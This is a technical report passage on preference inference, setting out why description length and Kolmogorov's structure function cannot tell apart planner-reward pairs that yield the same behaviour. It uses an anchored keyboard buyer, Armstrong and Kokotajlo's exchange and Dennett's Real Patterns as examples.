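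Armstrong answered that physicists try to predict events, including the results of experiments nobody has run. The equivalent task for behaviour is to find the policy, and simplicity can help with that. With unlimited data and computing power, physicists could finish their task, but we would still have to decide how to divide the policy into a planner and a reward. Armstrong's *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws a similar distinction between the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats something as an agent in order to predict it, and a "preference stance", which looks for preferences in order to satisfy them.

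But scientists also ask counterfactual questions, and Kokotajlo pointed out that these require separating laws from conditions. Suppose we ask whether anyone would have launched a nuclear missile if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. We change the conditions, keep the laws fixed and work out what follows. If the law is that E happens, changing the conditions makes no difference, and we conclude that publishing the codes would have been harmless.

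One commenter agreed that the shortest pair might well fail at counterfactuals in physics too, but still expected physics to run on simple laws that hold whatever the starting conditions. The same commenter said it would be astonishing if people had a reward in their heads that they were trying to maximise. Another commenter noted that the history of the universe shows the same laws acting on many different conditions. By contrast, we see a person's planner combined with only one reward, and an experimenter cannot give that person different values to see how the same planner would act on them.

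The physics analogy therefore still counts against inferring that simplicity fails just because degenerate pairs are nearly minimal. But it gives little reason to think that simplicity succeeds with values, where the features that make laws easy to separate from conditions are missing.

The commenter who doubted that people have a reward in their heads also argued that if N decompositions have similar complexity, the chance that the intended one is the shortest is about 1/N. Kokotajlo replied that even small differences in complexity matter. Adding a pointless twist to a theory makes it slightly longer, so a search by length reaches the plain version first. That is true if the rivals are twists on the intended pair, but if behaviour comes from some other mechanism, the intended pair may itself be the version with additions.

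### Two zip files

Armstrong's main argument in the exchange was about information, and he illustrated it with two files, both compressed as far as possible. The first unpacks into an image that stands for the policy. The second unpacks into the same image plus a large, complex one that stands for the bias function. The second file has to be larger as long as the two images are at least slightly independent.

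Kokotajlo objected that this begs the question. If the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true, the intended pair compresses to about the same size as the policy, so including the bias function adds little length. Armstrong granted that there might be a simple way to construct the bias function from the policy, but took the fact that nobody had found one as evidence against it.

Kokotajlo is right about the logic. Suppose the other image is a photographic negative of the first. It is just as large and detailed, but the second file needs only one extra instruction to produce it. So we can't judge from the amount of detail in human bias whether the intended explanation is longer than its rivals until we know how much of that detail we could derive from the behaviour.

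Armstrong later restated the argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, claiming that biases and preferences together contain more information than the full policy. A commenter doubted this because behaviour contains a lot of information that we normally treat as irrelevant to preferences. Armstrong replied that "humans are always fully rational" explains all behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. But that explanation needs a reward function that encodes the whole policy, and the shortest way to encode the policy might include the biases. The policy even covers what people would say if asked which of their choices were mistakes.

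### The gap in bits

We can state the disagreement exactly with the chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose rewards take only finitely many values, so that a finite string can represent any planner-reward pair. Let π* be the shortest program for the policy π, and let K(p, R | π*) be the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair when it receives π* as input. By the chain rule, the complexity of π and the pair together is

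K(π, p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*) + O(1),

where O(1) is an error that stays below a fixed constant however long the strings are. Since running p on R produces π, a program for the pair needs only a fixed addition to output π as well. The left-hand side is therefore K(p, R) + O(1), which gives

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*) + O(1).

The last complexity term is the gap between the complexity of the pair and that of the policy. Under the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis the intended pair's gap is about zero, and under Conjecture 9 it is large. All compatible pairs share the policy's complexity, so it doesn't affect their order. The bias function B matters only through K(B | π*), the information needed to compute B from π*. Because a short program computes B from the pair, the gap is at least K(B | π*), up to a constant. Armstrong and Mindermann's disputed assumption is that this quantity exceeds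 about 5C.

The formula uses π*, the shortest program for π, because conditioning on π itself would add a logarithmic error. *The Informational Cost of Structure* (2026) explains that conditioning on the shortest program keeps the error constant. For a policy with a complexity of a billion bits, the logarithmic error could be around 30 bits, which corresponds to odds of a billion to one. The shortest program avoids this error because its length is K(π), which no program can compute from π alone.

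One half of the chain rule is easy. We can join the shortest program for π to a program that turns π* into the pair, so K(p, R) is at most K(π) plus the gap, up to a constant. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves the harder half by adding up probabilities. Applied to planner-reward pairs, the proof runs as follows:

- Give each compatible pair a weight of 2^−K(p, R). Every program for such a pair becomes a program for π once we add an instruction to run the planner.
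- By a result known as the coding theorem, the weights of all programs for π add up to at most a constant times 2^−K(π). The compatible pairs therefore cannot have more total weight than that, again up to a constant.
- Divide each pair's weight by 2^−K(π). The results sum to at most a constant, so after rescaling we can treat them as probabilities and give likelier pairs shorter codes.
- Someone who has π* can then identify a pair with K(p, R) − K(π) bits, up to a constant, so the gap is no larger than this.

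An observer with a simplicity prior who learns the whole policy should give the intended pair a probability of about 2^−gap, up to a constant factor. This follows from the same sum, because the indifferent pair alone has a weight of at least 2^−K(π), up to a constant factor, so all the compatible pairs together have roughly that weight. With a gap of 20 bits, the probability is about one in a million.

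We can also put an upper limit on the number of rivals with a small gap. Every pair with a gap of at most c bits has a program of at most c bits that produces it from π*. There are 2^(c+1) − 1 binary strings of length c or less, so at most that many pairs can have a gap that small. For c = 10, the limit is 2,047 pairs. The gap is therefore the amount of information, beyond complete knowledge of the behaviour, that someone must supply to name the intended pair.

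Chaitin (2003), in *From Philosophy to Program Size*, shows that an object has about 2^c programs within c bits of the shortest, and that we can easily obtain any one of them from any other. So if the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true, a short program could convert the greedy pair into the intended one. Armstrong said that two bits would be enough to exclude the degenerate pairs, but that others almost as degenerate would replace them. By the time we had excluded those as well, we would have specified the intended pair by hand, and the gap is the number of bits this would take.

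Even a small gap may not be small enough. Suppose a shop offers the anchored buyer the keyboard at every possible price, so that the policy reveals the whole rule, $18.75 + s/4. One short program finds the digits that equal the valuation they produce. Since 18.75 + 25/4 = 25, it recovers the intended value of $25. Another averages the valuation over all the digits and gets about $31.13. A third sets the digits to 00 and gets $18.75. Each value has a simple planner that reproduces the rule:

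| Value of the keyboard | What the planner does with the digits s |
|---|---|
| $25 | Moves the valuation a quarter of the way towards s |
| $31.13 | Adds a quarter of the difference between s and 49.5 |
| $18.75 | Adds a quarter of s |

All three pairs have small gaps, and the differences between them may be no larger than the constant error in the formula. The description lengths do not clearly favour $25, though a psychologist might choose it because of a theory about how anchoring works.

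Kokotajlo suspects that the simplest account of human behaviour will have many components that do not divide neatly into a planner and a reward. People would then have to debate which components a machine should serve and which it should improve on. If there were 20 components and each could go on either side, there would be 2^20, or about a million, ways to sort them, and naming the intended one could take up to 20 bits. A difference in length of this size seems more plausible than no difference or one comparable to the complexity of the whole policy. Twenty bits would add very little to the length of a human policy, but a simplicity prior would still give the intended sorting a probability of only about one in a million.

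### One bit left over

If the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true and the intended pair has a gap of about zero, then by Proposition 8 so does the pair with both signs reversed. Choosing between them requires one bit of information.

Kokotajlo objected that this would count against Occam's razor in every field, since we can add a double negation to any theory. We can, but in other fields the addition does no harm. If physicists reversed the sign of every electric charge, the force between any two charges would stay the same, because it depends on the product of the charges. An engineer can use either convention and build the same motor. But for a machine that shops for the buyer, the missing bit determines whether it always or never buys the $30 keyboard.

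## How algorithmic statistics splits data into structure and noise

This report has so far compared explanations by their total length. Algorithmic statistics also divides that length into a part for the regularities in the data and a part for the noise.

The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed this division in a talk in Tallinn in 1973 or 1974 (accounts differ). His only written record of it is an abstract of a few lines from 1974. Vereshchagin and Vitányi reproduce the abstract in English in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, and also quote the information theorist Tom Cover, who remembered spending many hours trying to understand the motivation for Kolmogorov's proposal.

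Kolmogorov wanted a statistics that does not assume the data came from a random process. Classical methods are usually guaranteed to succeed with high probability, but they may still fail on the data at hand. Vereshchagin and Vitányi imagine tossing a fair coin 100,000 times and getting only zeros. A method that identifies the fair coin as the source would be correct about the cause but still a bad method, because a fair coin doesn't explain the zeros. They conclude that statistics should aim to model the data as well as possible, whether or not the model is what produced them.

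### Finite sets as models

In Kolmogorov's proposal, a model of a binary string x is a finite set S of strings that contains x. A small set represents many properties of x, and a large set represents few. The complexity of the model, K(S), is the length of the shortest program that prints all the members of S and then halts. If S has |S| members, we can pick out any one of them by its position in the list, which takes log|S| bits (all logarithms here are to base 2). Together, these make a two-part code for x with a length of

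K(S) + log|S|.

Since the two parts are enough to reproduce x, this sum cannot be less than K(x), apart from a constant.

The program for S must list every member of S and then halt. If it could keep adding members without ever indicating that the list was complete, the set of all strings with complexity at most k would have a very short program and would count as a good explanation of every string of complexity k (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016, *Algorithmic statistics*).

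Statisticians usually work with probability distributions instead of sets, but the difference is small. Suppose a distribution gives x a probability of 2^−m. At most 2^m strings can be at least as probable as x, because probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so x has an index of at most m bits in the set of those strings. Describing this set takes little more information than describing the distribution and m.

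### A string with 300 ones

Let x be a string of 1,000 binary digits, of which 300 are ones in no discernible order. One model of x is the set of all binary strings of that length. A program that specifies this set contains little more than the number 1,000, so we can allow 20 bits for it. The index of x within the set then takes 1,000 bits.

A better model is the set of strings with exactly 300 ones. Its program must also contain the number 300, so we allow 40 bits for it. The number of ways to place 300 ones among 1,000 positions is about 2^876, so the index takes about 876 bits and the whole code takes about 916. If x has no other regularity, no description is much shorter than this, so K(x) is about 916 bits.

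The table compares several models of x. The bit counts of 20, 30 and 40 are round figures because the exact values depend on the programming language, and the table leaves out small overheads.

| Model | Bits to name the set | Bits of index | Total | Randomness deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 digits | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 104 |
| At most a third ones | 30 | 914 | 944 | 28 |
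| Exactly 300 ones | 40 | 876 | 916 | 0 |
| One of 2^100 equal parts of the set with 300 ones | 140 | 776 | 916 | 0 |
| x alone | 916 | 0 | 916 | 0 |
| Exactly 300 ones, with one unrelated string left out | 916 | 876 | 1,792 | 0 |

The set of all strings underfits because it captures only x's length. The set containing only x overfits because it makes the position of every digit part of the pattern.

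### Typical members

The last column measures how well each model fits. The *randomness deficiency* of x in S is

log|S| − K(x | S),

where K(x | S) is the complexity of x when the program receives S as input. If the deficiency is near zero, the quickest way to pick x out of S is to give its position in the list. In that case x is a typical member of S. A large deficiency means that x has some special property that allows a shorter description.

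Large deficiencies are rare. Fewer than one in 2^c members of a set have a deficiency of more than c bits, for the same reason that few strings have short descriptions. In the set of all strings, x has a deficiency of 104 bits, and a fair coin would produce a string with a deficiency that large less than once in 10^30 attempts. But x is typical of the set of strings with 300 ones. A string of 300 ones followed by 700 zeros belongs to the same set but has a deficiency there of nearly 876 bits, since a very short program prints it. Grünwald and Vitányi use such strings to show that a model that suits most members of a set can be wrong for an unusually regular one.

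A typical member has every simple property that nearly all members of the set share. Vereshchagin and Vitányi illustrate this with the example of sending a picture of rain through a narrow channel. The sender can transmit a model, "rain", and let the receiver choose the drops at random. The new picture will differ from the original in almost every drop, but it will serve just as well.

Kolmogorov called a string (α, β)-*stochastic* if it has a model of complexity at most α in which its randomness deficiency is at most β. When both numbers are small, the string has a simple model that explains everything important about it. The string with 300 ones is (40, 0)-stochastic on the figures above. A string of 500 coin tosses followed by 500 zeros is also roughly (40, 0)-stochastic, because it is a typical member of the set of strings whose second half is all zeros.

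### Sufficient statistics

The statistician Ronald Fisher called a summary of data a *sufficient statistic* if it contains all the relevant information in the sample. If we toss a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, the number of heads is sufficient. Given that number, every order of heads and tails is equally likely whatever the bias, so we learn nothing more about the bias from the order.

Gács, Tromp and Vitányi develop a counterpart for single strings in *Algorithmic Statistics*. A set S is sufficient for x if its two-part code is about as short as the shortest description of x, so that K(S) + log|S| ≈ K(x). (Strictly, the statistic is the shortest program for the set.) A sufficient set also fits well, because up to a constant

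K(x) ≤ K(S) + K(x | S) ≤ K(S) + log|S|.

If the two ends are equal, the middle equals them too, so K(x | S) = log|S| and the deficiency is zero.

In the table, three sets are sufficient: the set with exactly 300 ones, its smaller part and x alone. The simplest is the minimal sufficient statistic, and its complexity is called the sophistication of x. The additional bits in more complex sufficient sets describe noise. On this account, the string contains 40 bits of structure and 876 bits of noise. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, a 2026 paper, makes the same division but measures both parts relative to a chosen class of models.

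Gács and colleagues observe that information can usually be divided into a meaningful and a meaningless part in many ways. In a painting, the meaningful part could be the scene, the brush strokes or finer detail, depending on what interests the viewer. They wanted a mathematical condition that would force a sensible division. The condition they use depends only on description length, so it produces the same division whatever the viewer cares about.

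### The structure function

For each complexity limit α, Kolmogorov's structure function h_x(α) is the smallest value of log|S| among the sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α. This is roughly the number of bits needed to identify x within the smallest such set.

We can plot h_x(α) against α, with α on the horizontal axis. For the string with 300 ones, the curve starts at a height of 1,000 when α is 20 bits, which is just enough to name the set of all strings. It falls steeply as larger values of α allow better models, reaching 914 at 30 bits and 876 at 40. After that, each extra bit of model shortens the index by only one bit, so the curve falls in a straight line until it reaches zero at 916 bits.

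That diagonal is the *sufficiency line*, K(x) − α. The curve cannot go below it by more than a constant, because otherwise the two-part code would be shorter than K(x). The curve also falls by at least one bit for each additional bit of complexity, apart from small logarithmic deviations, because we can cut a set in half, keep the half that contains x and use one more bit to specify which half. The curve first reaches the line at the minimal sufficient statistic and, because of these two constraints, stays close to it from then on.

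In his abstract, Kolmogorov used the curve to distinguish two senses of "random". A string is random in a negative sense if it has no short description. It is random in a positive sense, the one that matters for probability, only if its curve also reaches the diagonal at a small α.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that essentially every curve shape within these constraints belongs to some string, including curves that fall in several steps. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, Bédard and Bergeron (2022) interpret each steep drop as a new model that captures some but not all of the string's regularities. They prove that the height of a drop equals the reduction in randomness deficiency from one such model to the next, up to a logarithmic error. By their definition, a string with several of these models shows emergence, as when a large physical system has regularities at more than one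 level of detail.

The shape of the curve depends little on how we write the data down. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that if a program can translate every string into another and back, the translation moves the curve by at most about the program's length. Swapping every 0 and 1, for example, leaves the curve almost unchanged.

### Why short codes find good models

There are now two ways to judge a model. We can ask whether x is a typical member of the set, or whether the set gives a short two-part code. Vereshchagin and Vitányi's main theorem connects the two. Among models of complexity at most α, the smallest possible randomness deficiency is

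h_x(α) + α − K(x),

up to an error that grows with the logarithm of the string's length. This is the height of the curve above the sufficiency line. For models of at most 20 bits, it is 1,000 + 20 − 916 = 104, as in the table. A model that gives the shortest two-part code at some level of complexity is therefore also close to the best fit available at that level.

The converse is false, as the last row of the table shows. If we remove one unrelated string from the set of strings with 300 ones, x remains a typical member and the fit is perfect. But the program now has to specify the missing string, which takes another 876 bits and makes the code almost twice as long as it needs to be.

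Vereshchagin and Shen's proof shows why a wasteful model like this is never the only good one. By the chain rule, the two-part code for a model S is longer than K(x) by the model's randomness deficiency plus K(S | x), the number of bits needed to specify S given x. If K(S | x) is k bits, then about 2^k sets of the same size and complexity as S must contain x. Otherwise, we could list them all and identify S by its position in fewer than k bits.

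Suppose these sets have complexity i and 2^j members each. There are about 2^i such sets, so their sizes add up to about 2^(i+j). A string that belongs to 2^k of the sets is counted 2^k times in that total, so there are at most about 2^(i+j−k) such strings. Dividing these strings into batches of 2^j gives about 2^(i−k) batches. The batch that contains x is a new model of the same size, and naming it takes k fewer bits. The full proof also has to deal with the fact that nobody can tell when the list of sets is complete. In the example, any of roughly 2^876 strings could have been the one left out, so by the theorem, there is a model about 876 bits simpler. The set with all of those strings restored is such a model.

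This matters because we cannot measure the fit directly. Vereshchagin and Shen imagine several scientists competing to explain the same data, each offering a set and a program that prints it. None of them can prove that the randomness deficiency is small, even when it is, but they can all add the length of the program to the logarithm of the size of the set. By the theorem, choosing the lowest sum will, in the long run, select a model that fits about as well as possible. This guarantee holds with certainty for each individual string, and it does not require the true source to be among the models.

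The sum has to include the full index, log|S|, even when x has a shorter description within the set. In the earlier example of the coin that gave only zeros, a very short program can pick out the string of zeros from the set of all strings of that length. If we counted only that program, a fair coin would seem as good an explanation as a coin that always gives zero. Counting the full index adds 100,000 bits to the sum for the fair coin and none to the sum for the coin that always gives zero.

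### Strings that have no simple good model

Some strings are not stochastic for any small α and β. To construct one, take all the sets that have at most 2^600 members and a complexity of at most 300 bits. There are fewer than 2^301 such sets, so together they contain fewer than 2^901 strings, and most strings of 1,000 digits are in none of them. Let u be the first 1,000-digit string that is in none of them. Any model of u with a complexity of at most 300 bits has more than 2^600 members.

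Yet u has a complexity of only about 300 bits. We can find u if we know which programs of up to 300 bits halt. Given the one that runs longest before halting, we can run all the others for the same length of time and see which sets they print. So K(u | S) is at most about 300 for every S, and the deficiency of u in any of its simple models is at least 600 − 300 = 300 bits. Ignoring logarithmic terms, u is not (300, 300)-stochastic.

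A more careful argument shows that such strings exist whenever α + β is smaller than the length of the string by a logarithmic margin. In the extreme case, the curve stays as high as it can until α reaches K(x) and then drops straight to zero. These *antistochastic* strings have essentially no model between the set of all strings and the string itself. If an antistochastic string of 1,000 digits has a complexity of 400 bits, we can erase any 600 digits and recover them from the remaining 400 and a few extra bits of information.

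Ordinary random processes almost never produce non-stochastic strings. Vereshchagin and Shen show that when a randomised program outputs n digits, the probability that the output has no good model (one with deficiency of order log n) of complexity α or less is at most about 2^−α, times a power of n and a constant that depends on the program. This is because every non-stochastic string contains a great deal of information about which programs halt, an explanation that goes back to the computer scientist Leonid Levin. No algorithm can compute this information in general, and a random process is very unlikely to produce it by chance. The string u was built from exactly this information.

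Levin told Vereshchagin and Vitányi that he had never published on the subject because he did not believe non-stochastic strings could exist in the world. They were less sure, and suggested that a small sample from a complex process would typically be non-stochastic. The probability bound allows for this, because its constant grows with the length of the program. But *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (Epstein, 2024) cites a stronger result, which limits the halting information in the output to the amount already in the program, except with small probability. So even a complex process with a long program will almost always produce stochastic strings if the program contains little halting information.

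### Which sets should count as models

Epstein uses this result to object to the theory. If real data contain almost no information about halting, every real string has a curve that falls to the sufficiency line almost at once. Some very simple set will then be a sufficient statistic for it, whatever the data are like. Epstein compares this to a scientific theory that no observation could contradict, and concludes that dividing data into model and noise is informative only if we severely restrict the allowed models.

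The sets responsible come from listing all strings with a complexity of at most m, in the order in which a computer finds them, and cutting the list into blocks whose sizes are powers of two. Vereshchagin and Shen show that, for the right m, the block containing x is close to the best possible model. But the information in that block is nearly the same as the first few digits of the number of strings on the list, which has nothing to do with x in particular.

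Vereshchagin and Shen give the example of an old recording damaged by dust and scratches. Ideally, the minimal sufficient statistic would contain the original music and leave the scratches as noise. But two unrelated recordings could have the same block as their model, which they write "looks like a failure".

One remedy is to allow only models of a familiar kind. Users of the minimum description length principle, an applied relative of the theory, might consider only Markov chains, in which the probability of each digit depends on the few digits before it. A computer can then find the shortest two-part code.

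Another remedy is to require a *strong* model, one that can be computed from x by a short program that halts on every string. Banerjee (2026) explains in *Orbits as Strong Models* that such models essentially come from simple ways of sorting all strings into classes. For instance, counting the ones sorts 1,000-digit strings into 1,001 classes, one of which is the set of strings with exactly 300 ones. Requiring a strong model excludes the blocks but keeps the model a statistician would choose.

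Any restriction on the models can also hide real structure. Banerjee studies models based on linear symmetries, which are reversible linear transformations of a string, and proves that some strings have a simple structure that no such model can capture with a short description. If a search among these models fails, the string lacks symmetric structure but isn't necessarily random. What counts as noise therefore depends partly on which models we consider.

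### Errors, computation and single strings

No program can compute the structure function, just as none can compute K(x). But a program can approach it from above by running all programs in parallel and keeping the shortest two-part code found so far. The best model found eventually stops changing, but nobody can tell when. No program can find a minimal sufficient statistic either, even when given both x and K(x). The smallest randomness deficiency that models of a given complexity can achieve is even harder to find, because no program can approach it steadily from above or from below.

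The theorems also hold only up to an error of some constant times the logarithm of the string's length. For 1,000 digits, the logarithm is about 10, so an error of a few times that would be as large as the 40 bits of structure in the example. The 104-bit advantage over the set of all strings is more secure because it is larger. Gács and colleagues warn that for very regular data, which are what we most want to understand, the error can exceed all the other terms in the equation. They get sharper results with a more precise version of complexity.

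Finally, the theory describes a single finite string, though a model does make predictions within that string. Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe a method that predicts each digit by taking the members of S that match the digits so far and finding what fraction continue with a one. For the set with 300 ones, the first digit has a 30 percent chance of being a one. If 160 ones have appeared among the first 500 digits, the chance for the next digit is 140 in 500, or 28 percent. The earlier digits always determine the last one. The total penalty for these predictions is exactly log|S|, or 876 bits.

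But the set contains no strings of 1,001 digits, so it can't be used to predict the next digit. Vereshchagin and Shen point out that people often care more about next month's oil price than about a model that fits past prices. They also note that researchers can usually repeat an experiment and often know something about the device that produced the data, but the basic theory uses neither advantage.

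## What the split does to a record of human choices

A record of behaviour is a finite string, so algorithmic statistics applies to it. One example is the buyer who anchors on a two-digit number, s. Before each of 1,000 purchases, the buyer hears a new s, drawn uniformly from 00 to 99, and names a price. The price is normally distributed with mean $18.75 + s/4 and standard deviation $5, and we record it to the nearest dollar.

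The observer knows the digits, so a model only has to describe the prices given the digits. It is convenient here to use a probability distribution P as the model instead of a set. The number of bits needed to pick out the record x is then −log P(x), which replaces the index log|S|, and the two-part code has length

K(P) − log P(x).

### Where random error goes

Under the right distribution, recording each price to the nearest dollar takes about 4.4 bits on average, given a scatter of $5. The distribution is a formula with three numbers, and we can allow 60 bits for it. The whole record then takes about 4,430 bits, and all but 60 of them describe the scatter.

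Moving the scatter into the model would not shorten the code, because no short rule predicts the scatter. Every bit removed from the second part would add at least one bit to the first. Leaving the scatter out is also safe. Vereshchagin and Shen show that large randomness deficiencies are as rare for distributions as for sets, so a record drawn at random from P will almost always be typical of P.

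The observer does not have to assume in advance how often the buyer slips or how large the slips are, unlike someone who fixes the noise parameter of a Boltzmann planner. Nobody has to suggest anchoring either, whereas Evans and colleagues had to suggest hyperbolic discounting for their walker. A search for the shortest two-part code covers every computable rule, so with unlimited computing power and a long enough record it would find $18.75 + s/4.

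But the $5 scatter in the second part of the code could come from carelessness, or from moods that change what the keyboard is worth to the buyer that day, like the private shocks in the economists' model. The code is the same length in both cases, so the second part cannot be read as a list of mistakes.

### What the anchor is worth in bits

An observer who overlooks the anchor needs a longer code than necessary to record the purchases. Suppose this observer is sure that the buyer values the keyboard at $25 and that the scatter is $5. If the average price at a given s is d dollars away from $25, the code wastes an average of d²/(2 × 5²) natural units of information per purchase, each about 1.44 bits. The average price over all digits is $6.125 too high, which contributes 37.5 to the average of d². The variation with s contributes another 52.1. The total is 89.6, so the average waste is 89.6/50,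 or 1.79 units, which is about 2.6 bits per purchase.

An observer who estimates the mean and spread from the data does better. The estimates are a mean of $31.13 and a standard deviation of $8.78. That gives a variance of 77.1, compared with 25 for the true scatter. The waste is half the base-2 logarithm of 77.1/25, or about 0.8 bits per purchase.

Suppose that adding the anchor to the model takes 20 bits. Like the other model lengths here, 20 is a round figure that depends on the programming language. The last column of the table gives the number of purchases needed, on average, for the anchor to shorten the encoding of the purchases by those 20 bits.

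| Model of the price | Bits to state the model | Bits for 1,000 prices | Total | Purchases before the anchor pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25, scatter $5 | 40 | 6,950 | 6,990 | 8 |
| $31.13, scatter $5 | 40 | 5,870 | 5,910 | 14 |
| $31.13, scatter $8.78 | 40 | 5,180 | 5,220 | 25 |
| $18.75 + s/4, scatter $5 | 60 | 4,370 | 4,430 | – |

After 1,000 purchases, the best model without the anchor gives a code 790 bits longer than the model with it. The record is therefore atypical of the simpler model by about 790 bits, which is far more than any plausible error in the lengths we assumed.

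The observer now knows that the price follows s. But the last row of the table covers both the buyer who anchors and the accurate buyer who likes high digits, because the same model describes both.

### One distribution for every compatible pair

The reason is general, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let a planner p and a reward function R produce the policy π, where π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s. Consider a record x of actions a₁, …, aₙ in situations s₁, …, sₙ. If we treat the situations as given, the pair assigns the record the probability

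P(x) = π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ).

The planner and the reward appear on the right-hand side only through π. If another pair, p′ and R′, produces the same policy, its distribution P′ is identical to P. It follows that

- K(P′) = K(P), so the first part of the code has the same length;
- −log P′(x) = −log P(x), so the second part does too;
- the randomness deficiency, −log P(x) − K(x | P), is the same;
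- if P is a sufficient statistic for the record, or the simplest one, so is P′.

The structure function h_x gives the best fit at each level of model complexity. We compute it from x alone, by searching over all the sets that contain x, so we cannot use its shape, or any quantity derived from it, to tell which of two compatible pairs is right. When the situations a person meets depend on their earlier actions, the formula gains a factor for each transition, but these factors belong to the environment and are the same for both pairs.

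The equality holds for the three degenerate pairs, the sign-reversed pair, and the accurate buyer with odd tastes. It holds at every n, so more data cannot help.

Since a planner-reward pair is itself a program, we could count the length of that program, K(p, R), in place of K(P). We would then again be comparing whole explanations by total length. The two counts differ by the gap from the chain rule, which depends on the pair and the policy but not on the record, so it stays the same however many purchases the record contains.

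Restricting the models does not help either. Vereshchagin and Shen's uninformative blocks are a good reason to admit only some sets or distributions, but any rule for admitting distributions either admits P or excludes it, regardless of which planner-reward pair we had in mind. A rule that favoured one pair over another would have to be about planners and rewards. It might assume, for example, that planners which anchor are more common than rewards which depend on social security numbers. That may well be true, but it is an assumption about people, and the theory does not include it.

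Economists who compare theories by description length meet the same limit in practice. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, scores a theory by how well its best-fitting version predicts the data, and adds a penalty for how well the theory could have fitted every other possible set of data. Cueva prefers this penalty partly because it depends only on the set of distributions a theory allows, not on how the theory is written down. One application compares accounts of why people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Cueva leaves out a model of reciprocity because it is observationally equivalent there to a model in which people care about others' welfare to a degree that depends on who is ahead. Returning a favour and caring about someone's welfare are different motives, and a machine acting for such a person might need to distinguish them, but a method that compresses choices treats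 them as one model.

### Biases too rare to pay for themselves

The split can also misclassify a systematic bias as noise. In a record of ten purchases, describing the anchor takes 20 bits and saves only about 8 over the refitted model, so the shortest code leaves it out. The observer concludes that the buyer values the keyboard at around $31 and is erratic. Because the anchor raises prices more than it lowers them, treating it as noise also raises the estimate of the keyboard's value to the buyer.

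A bias that appears rarely causes the same problem as a short record. If the buyer hears a pair of digits before only one purchase in fifty, the observer needs about 400 purchases before including the anchor shortens the total description. A single striking case is not normally enough, since even the highest anchor, 99, shifts the average price by only $18.50 from $25, which saves about 10 bits. Many of the decisions in which mistakes matter most, such as buying a house or choosing a career, occur only a few times in a life.

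The experiment by Ariely and colleagues illustrates how much data is needed to detect a bias. Each student had one social security number, so no single student's offer for the keyboard could reveal any dependence on it. If offers were roughly normal, using the correlation of .516 between digits and offers saves 0.22 bits per answer, or about 12 bits across the 55 students. A 20-bit anchor term would need about 90 answers to shorten the code overall, so on the keyboard data alone the shortest code would treat anchoring, one of the best-known biases in psychology, as scatter. The other five products provided more evidence. The psychologists' prior interest in anchoring also helped, because someone who already has the idea needs fewer bits to state it. If the anchor term took only 5 bits, 23 answers would be enough.

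A person's values do not necessarily enter the model before their biases. As we allow the model more bits, the structure function falls in steps, and the size of each step depends on how many bits a regularity saves in the particular record. A rare but deeply held value would therefore enter as late as a rare bias. The anchor's place in the curve also depends on the digits the buyer happens to hear. If the digits ran only from 00 to 09, the same buyer, with the same planner, would have to make about 1,360 purchases before including the anchor saved more bits than it used.

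### Dennett's rival interpreters

Daniel Dennett examines disagreements over pattern and noise in *Real Patterns* (1991). He starts with pictures of 900 dots, in which a program has printed black and white bars and then changed some of the dots at random. He defines such data as having a pattern if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every dot. This is close to the idea behind two-part codes, although Dennett takes it from Gregory Chaitin's work on randomness, not Kolmogorov's.

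In Dennett's example, two observers, Jones and Brown, bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found a further regularity in what Jones calls noise, and uses a more complicated pattern with an error rate of only 5 percent. Jones answers that the simple pattern takes less work, leaves time for more bets and makes just as much money. Dennett thinks there may be no grounds for calling either of them wrong. Which pattern is preferable depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort we can put into avoiding them.

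Algorithmic statistics applies a stricter standard. If Jones has an error rate of 25 percent, recording which predictions fail takes 0.81 bits per item for Jones and 0.29 for Brown. If Brown's pattern also takes 500 more bits to state, Brown's total code becomes the shorter one after about 950 items, and from then on Jones's model misses structure in the data. Jones's defence is about the work of calculating, which Kolmogorov complexity does not measure.

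Cueva's prisoner's dilemma data provide an example of this kind of dispute. Each of 96 people stated in advance whether they would cooperate as first mover, and how they would answer cooperation and defection. Thirty-three chose to cooperate except in answer to defection, and 32 chose to defect in all three cases. A theory on which people give some weight to what would happen if the other player acted as they do fits the 33 exactly, but has to treat the 32 as noise. A theory on which people dislike unequal payoffs fits the 32 exactly and has to treat the 33 as noise. On Cueva's figures, once both theories allow for random error, the first gives a code about 42 bits shorter for the whole group, so in this case code length settles which split is better.

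In Dennett's more radical case, two interpreters, Brown and Jones, attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman named Ella, and sometimes predict different actions. When their predictions differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, with no pattern that either could use to improve. Each puts the failures down to noise. Dennett concludes that both could be reliable over the long run, and that there would then be no deeper fact about whose attributions are correct.

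This does not quite hold as a claim about prediction. If Brown gives 90 percent to steak and Jones gives 90 percent to lobster whenever they disagree, and each is right half the time, each needs an average of 1.74 bits to encode such a meal. Someone who averages their forecasts gives each dish 50 percent and needs only 1 bit. Averaging also helps with any other two forecasters who have equal records but differ, because the logarithm penalises confident errors so heavily. If adding the second interpretation to the first takes 500 bits, the combination gives a shorter code than either alone after about 680 disagreements. In a long enough record, then, neither interpretation is a sufficient statistic. But the averaged forecast does not attribute any one set of desires to Ella, so it does not help an observer who wants to know what she values.

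The case closest to planners and rewards is in a footnote, where Dennett refers to an earlier essay about two people who agree exactly on a machine's future behaviour but interpret it as carrying out different computations. Both think the machine occasionally makes errors, but they disagree about which cases are errors. Dennett says that the question of which machine it really is "has no answer". This goes further than the equality argument, which shows only that the answer is not in the record of behaviour. That argument leaves open whether the answer could be found elsewhere, such as in the machine's internal construction or its designer's intentions.

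### Replies to Dennett

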